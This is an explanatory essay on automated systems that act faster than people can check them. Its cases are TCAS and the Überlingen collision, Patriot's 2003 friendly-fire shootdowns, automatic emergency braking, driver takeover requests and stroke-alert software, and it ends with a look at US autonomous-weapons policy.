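Two airliners on a collision course face a physical deadline, as does a ship with a missile approaching, but the airliners' crews are not trying to deceive each other. Cars, hospitals and air-defence batteries also use machines that can produce an answer before a person can check it. The times below are typical, except for Patriot's, which come from a single incident.

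| Case | Time available | Time a person needs | If nobody acts | Cost of acting needlessly | Cost of failing to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision avoidance | 15 to 35 s | 5 s to start obeying, far longer to check | The aircraft may collide | A small change of height | Everyone aboard both aircraft |
| Patriot air defence | About 1 min | Probably longer, without a full picture of the airspace | A real missile hits, a friendly aircraft flies on | A friendly aircrew | The battery or the troops it protects |
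| Emergency braking | 1 to 2 s | About 1.5 s to start braking when surprised | The car crashes | A jolt, sometimes a crash from behind | A crash |
| Driver takeover | Often 5 to 10 s | About 3 s to respond, longer to drive well | The car has to stop itself | An interruption | A crash |
| Stroke alert | Hours, with more brain damage each minute | Up to an hour to reach a specialist | Hospital staff read the scan as usual | A specialist's glance at a scan | Later treatment, or none |

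### Collision avoidance in the air

Most airliners carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System, or TCAS, which tracks nearby aircraft by their radio transponders. According to a booklet from the US aviation regulator, the FAA, TCAS estimates the time left before two aircraft meet by dividing the distance between them by the speed at which they are closing. Two aircraft ten nautical miles apart and closing at 900 knots have 40 seconds.

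The crew first hears "traffic, traffic". If the danger remains, TCAS issues a resolution advisory, a spoken instruction such as "climb" or "descend". When both aircraft have the system, the two units coordinate by radio so that one crew climbs and the other descends.

The design of TCAS assumes that pilots start the manoeuvre it instructs within five seconds, or two and a half if the instruction becomes more urgent or reverses. That is long enough to obey, but not to find the other aircraft in the dark and work out where it is going. TCAS is formally a decision aid, since the pilot normally moves the controls, but it works as designed only if the pilot treats its advice as an order.

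On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner with 69 people aboard and a Boeing cargo aircraft with two were both flying at 36,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany. The official German inquiry, BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), reconstructed what happened from the flight recorders:

| Seconds before collision | Event |
|---|---|
| 50 | Both crews hear "traffic, traffic" |
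| 43 | The Swiss controller starts telling the Tupolev to descend |
| 36 | TCAS instructs the Boeing to descend and the Tupolev to climb, just as the Tupolev's pilot starts down |
| 29 | The controller repeats the instruction to descend |
| 22 | TCAS instructs the Boeing to descend faster |
| 13 | The Boeing's crew reports its descent to the controller |
| 8 | TCAS instructs the Tupolev to climb faster |
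| 0 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet |

All 71 people died. Three seconds after TCAS first advised a climb, the Tupolev's copilot pointed this out, and the instructor in command answered that the controller was guiding them down. The pilot flying then briefly pulled back on the controls, which stopped the descent from steepening, but pushed forward again after the controller repeated the instruction to descend.

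More time to look had not helped the Tupolev's crew much. They began discussing an aircraft on their display about two and a half minutes before the collision, trying to establish its position and height. The controller then told them about traffic to their right, but the Boeing was on their left. Half a minute before impact, the navigator thought the Boeing would pass beneath them.

Following the controller wasn't foolish in itself. The Tupolev had descended about 1,100 feet by the time of the collision, so if the Boeing had stayed level, they would probably have missed each other by roughly that height. They would also have missed if both crews had followed TCAS. The danger came from one crew following TCAS while the other followed a controller who didn't know what TCAS had advised.

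The BFU named the Tupolev's manoeuvre against the TCAS advice as an immediate cause, along with the controller's failure to notice the conflict in time. It also found that the rules on TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory. Regulators had left this unresolved for years, so the crew had to decide in a few seconds whether to follow the TCAS advice. The BFU also found that the air navigation company had for years tolerated one controller working alone at night while another rested.

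International rules now require pilots to follow the resolution advisory even if the controller has told them to do the opposite. *Case Study DHL 611 & Bashkirskie Avialinii 2937*, on the pilots' website Code7700, notes that American crews already worked this way. According to FAA guidance quoted by the Flight Safety Foundation, a crew that doesn't respond "effectively takes responsibility for achieving safe separation".

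The rule that pilots should obey TCAS, the aircraft collision-avoidance system, relies on evidence gathered in advance. The FAA's booklet reports safety studies in which TCAS prevented more than nine-tenths of the near-collisions that would have happened without it. The system also causes some near-collisions, so a pilot who always obeys it will occasionally be worse off. But a pilot who stops to judge each case uses up the seconds needed for the manoeuvre and may disrupt the coordination with the other aircraft.

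A needless manoeuvre also causes fairly little disruption if it is small, and the studies found that 90% of conflicts needed a height change of less than 300 feet. In service, though, pilots often climbed or descended much further than that, which disrupted the controllers' work. Engineers revised the software to reduce the number of advisories and the size of the manoeuvres. Airlines and the FAA had rejected collision-avoidance systems of the 1960s and 1970s because they would have raised too many unnecessary alarms near busy airports.

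After Überlingen, engineers also worked on how TCAS reverses its advice when one aircraft doesn't follow it. MIT Lincoln Laboratory (2018) describes a change proposed in 2004, after European analysts found weaknesses in these reversals. The version approved in 2008 can reverse its instructions in more of the cases where both aircraft are climbing or both are descending. It also replaced "adjust vertical speed" with "level off", because some pilots had responded to the old wording by steepening their climb or descent.

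TCAS gives pilots a combination of speed and accuracy that they couldn't reach by looking out of the window. Its task is very narrow, its main instructions are to climb or descend, and its performance has been measured. It doesn't protect against an aircraft without a working transponder, and it depends on the other aircraft reporting its height correctly.

### Patriot in 2003

The US Army's Patriot system shoots down missiles and aircraft. It has a semi-automatic mode, in which an operator must authorise each shot, and an automatic mode, in which it fires unless an operator stops it (Hawley, 2017). John Hawley, an Army psychologist who worked on the system for more than 35 years, writes in *Patriot Wars* that the automatic mode's logic came from Safeguard, a system built to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where there would be few friendly aircraft to hit by mistake.

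During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people. The first was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on 22 March. As it descended, its flight path matched the computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, and the battery crew's screen showed one coming straight at them. The aircraft didn't respond to the battery's electronic "friend or foe" query, probably because of a power fault that the aircrew didn't know about.

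The British inquiry, summarised in the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), found that the Patriot crew had about one minute to decide. If the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the US Army had trained crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system.

Waiting looks like the obvious choice only in hindsight, because a delay could have killed the crew if the target had been a missile rather than a Tornado. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command's investigators found no negligence and concluded that the crew had followed its procedures and rules of engagement. On that finding, the fault lies with the procedures rather than the crew, because they let weak evidence justify an irreversible act.

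Much of that weakness arose before the final minute. The computer's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from around the world, and the inquiry thought they should have been much narrower, based on what Iraq was known to have. The battery hadn't loaded one of the codes that coalition aircraft used to identify themselves. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so it had only a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and couldn't see the wider airspace. With the code and a proper data link, the crew might have recognised the aircraft in the same minute.

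The crew was also out of practice at this kind of judgement. In a briefing reported in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), the Army admitted that 12 years of training mainly against ballistic missiles had weakened operators' skill at keeping track of everything else in the air.

### When getting ready meant firing

After the Tornado was shot down, commanders wanted a second look before each shot. Hawley says they kept the system in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until someone brought a launcher back to ready.

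Radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track. The officer in charge at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to ready, intending only to prepare them. The batteries under the battalion's command were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. There was no missile to intercept, and the interceptor homed in on a US Navy F-18 and destroyed it.

The standby order was meant to give people time to become certain. It failed because the step that looked preparatory and reversible was the decision to fire. An Army board recommended reprimanding the officer for not aborting the interceptor in flight. Hawley considers that recommendation unfair and a case of hindsight bias.

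The Air Force, which controlled the Patriot units' operations, then withdrew their authority to fire without specific permission, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for crews to get permission first, so in Hawley's view the order took Patriot out of the fight. No more missiles came, so the risk of waiting for this extra check was never tested.

### A low error rate and a poor record

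The Defense Science Board (2005), an advisory committee to the Pentagon, judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. Its crews engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, and none did any damage. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same airspace as those nine missiles.

Of the 11 targets the system shot down, nine were real missiles and two were friendly aircraft, so almost one in five was a mistake. The rate looks much lower, about one in 20,000, when the two mistakes are measured against all 41,000 sorties. The board thought that a largely automatic system, with operators trained to trust it, would suit a heavy missile attack but was poorly suited to airspace with many friendly aircraft. It recommended more control by operators.

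People can also misidentify targets. In a third incident, a US pilot mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy one and fired on it.

More control also requires people who can use it. The general who asked for Hawley's help described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley argues that people are very bad at watching an automated system for long periods and then intervening correctly. He concludes that a system with an inadequately trained crew is fully automatic in practice, even if someone is sitting at the controls.

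Since the war, the Army has taught crews to question the system's classifications and has increased oversight of firing decisions. But Hawley wrote in 2017 that training was still too short and that similar mistakes recurred in tests when events didn't follow the script. He nevertheless supports automatic firing against a large salvo of missiles, where people couldn't keep up.

### US policy in late 2026

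The main US policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which dates from 2012 and was last rewritten in 2023. It requires that these weapons be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't require a person to approve every shot. Some supervised systems that defend bases and ships against very fast attacks are exempt from the most senior level of review.

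In June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Secretary of War 90 days, until early September, to update the directive and ordered annual reviews after that. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026), said the order could signal a major change in policy on autonomous weapons. The memorandum calls for AI systems that respect the chain of command but does not specify how much time a commander must have to intervene.

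The Pentagon's rules on choosing targets had already changed in April. *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg story carried by NDTV, reports that the revised doctrine describes an expected move from systems in which a person starts each action to systems in which AI starts it and a person monitors. It adds that the speed of future war may require completely autonomous systems, while acknowledging serious moral and legal problems. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

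Both statements can be true, because one is about the future and the other about current practice. But the official's assurance would be more informative if it specified how long the human has to decide. The people who shot down the Tornado were also in the loop, but they had about a minute to decide and were relying on a misleading symbol. Hawley says that "positive human control", an older requirement for systems like Patriot, was never clearly defined and had little effect on how the Army built or used them.

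The Pentagon is reorganising to use more autonomous weapons. On 30 September, Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered a plan for a new Autonomous Warfare Command by October 2027, according to the National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. Vincent (2026) reported on 2 December, in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, that the project's leaders had set deadlines for the next steps.

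### Cars that brake by themselves

A driver doing 50 km/h looks up and sees a stationary car 25 metres ahead, 1.8 seconds away. A surprised driver takes about 1.5 seconds to start braking and, even braking hard on a dry road, would hit the car at about 40 km/h. An automatic system that starts braking after 0.2 seconds would stop ten metres short of it.

The system could also use some of that margin to watch the obstacle for another 0.7 seconds and still stop in time, whereas the driver has no time to spare. Automatic emergency braking works in the interval when it is too late for a person to avoid the crash but the brakes can still prevent it.

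Some cars only warn the driver of a likely collision, while others warn and then brake. In 2017 Jessica Cicchino of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research group funded by insurers, compared police-reported crashes of cars with and without these systems. Warnings alone cut the rate at which cars hit the vehicle in front by 27%. Warnings with automatic braking cut that rate by 50%, and the rate of such crashes with injuries by 56%.

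People who drove cars with automatic braking had far fewer of these crashes without having to drive more slowly or leave a longer gap, so the braking improved their tradeoff between speed and safety. The cars in the two groups were different models, so braking may not explain the whole difference. Still, the difference is what one would expect if a warning often leaves the driver too little time to act on it.

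Automatic braking also carries risks. In the same study, cars with both systems were 20% more likely to be hit from behind, perhaps because they sometimes braked harder or more suddenly than the driver behind expected. Some systems also brake when there is nothing to avoid. In 2022 the US road safety regulator opened an investigation into 1.7 million Hondas after 278 complaints of unexpected braking, six of which alleged a collision with minor injuries. That is about one complaint for every 6,000 cars, although many affected drivers presumably never complained.

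A car that stops needlessly in front of a lorry on a motorway could kill someone, though the same stop on an empty street does little harm. The case for letting the car act therefore depends on its braking only when a crash is nearly certain. The 2024 US rule on automatic braking includes tests for needless braking, in which a car must drive over a steel plate and between two parked cars without braking hard.

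### Cars that ask for help

Some cars can steer and control their speed for long stretches, but alert the driver to take over when they reach their limits. By then, the driver has often been doing something else for half an hour.

A team led by Bo Zhang combined 129 studies of drivers taking over from automated driving in 2019 and found an average response time of about 2.7 seconds. At 120 km/h, a car covers 90 metres in that time. Response times vary widely, though. When Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton let drivers in a simulator take over without any urgency, the drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds.

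Hands on the wheel are also a poor sign that the driver is ready. Natasha Merat and colleagues found in 2014 that drivers in a simulator needed 35 to 40 seconds to stabilize their steering after taking back control. A designer who allowed three seconds, the average response time, would give the average driver only enough time to touch the controls.

In 2013 Christian Gold and colleagues gave drivers either five or seven seconds' notice of an obstacle. Drivers with less notice responded sooner but generally handled the situation worse. The ordinary speed-accuracy tradeoff still applies when a driver is asked to take over. A louder alarm may get the driver's hands to the wheel sooner, but it doesn't shorten the time needed to understand the traffic. An earlier request does help, if the car can detect its own limits soon enough.

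International rules for automated lane-keeping require the car to bring itself to a stop if the driver doesn't respond to a request to take over, normally no sooner than ten seconds after the request. Stopping in a motorway lane is risky, but usually less so than continuing with nobody in control. If a crash is imminent, the car must brake or swerve without waiting for the driver, because a person can't respond in time.

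### Stroke alerts

In many severe strokes, a clot blocks one of the large arteries that supply the brain. A specialist can often remove it with a fine tube threaded through a blood vessel, a procedure called thrombectomy. This can help some patients many hours after the stroke, but less of the brain survives the longer the artery stays blocked. There is therefore no sharp deadline, but even a correct decision does less good with every minute of delay.

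Traditionally, a technician scans the patient, a radiologist reads the scan, and someone then calls the specialist. Alert software examines the scan at the same time as the radiologist and messages the specialist's phone directly if it detects a blocked artery. The radiologist still reads the scan, and nobody operates because of the alert alone.

When the FDA, the US drug and device regulator, authorised the first such product in 2018, the evidence included a test on 300 scans. The software detected 87.8% of the blockages and correctly cleared 89.6% of the scans without one. Where the researchers could compare times, its alert reached a specialist after about seven minutes on average, compared with 59 minutes by the usual route.

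Suppose a hospital scans 1,000 patients, of whom 100 have a blocked large artery. At those rates, the software finds 88 of the blockages, misses 12, and raises about 94 false alarms, so more than half its alerts are wrong. That would be intolerable if each alert launched a missile, but if a specialist needs two minutes to dismiss each false alarm, all 94 take about three hours.

The 12 missed patients are no worse off than before, provided that everyone works as if the software didn't exist. But if a busy radiologist starts putting off reading scans that have no alert, those patients will wait longer than they would have without the software.

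An AI's predictions also influenced nurses in a study of intensive-care cases, described in AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025). Compared with when they worked alone, their assessments of patients were 53% to 67% better when the predictions were most correct, and 96% to 120% worse when the predictions were most misleading. They did badly even on cases they found easy without the AI.

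A randomised trial published in 2023 tested whether the alerts speed up treatment at four specialist stroke centres in Houston. The centres switched the software on at different, randomly assigned times, and the analysis included 243 patients who had a thrombectomy. With the alerts, the time from arrival to the start of the procedure fell by about 11 minutes.

That is far less than the 52 minutes saved on notification in the FDA's figures. The two figures measure different things, since a specialist who is notified sooner still has to examine the patient and assemble a team. The centres were also experienced, so they probably had less delay to remove. A small hospital that has to transfer its patients might gain more, or might find that the ambulance causes most of the delay.

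Jeffrey Saver and colleagues estimated in 2016, from earlier thrombectomy trials, that restoring blood flow 15 minutes sooner after arrival would leave 39 more patients in every 1,000 with less disability. If the benefit is proportional, restoring it 11 minutes sooner would help nearly 30 in every 1,000. The Houston trial was too small to detect a difference of that size in patients' recovery, so there is stronger evidence that treatment was faster than that patients recovered better.
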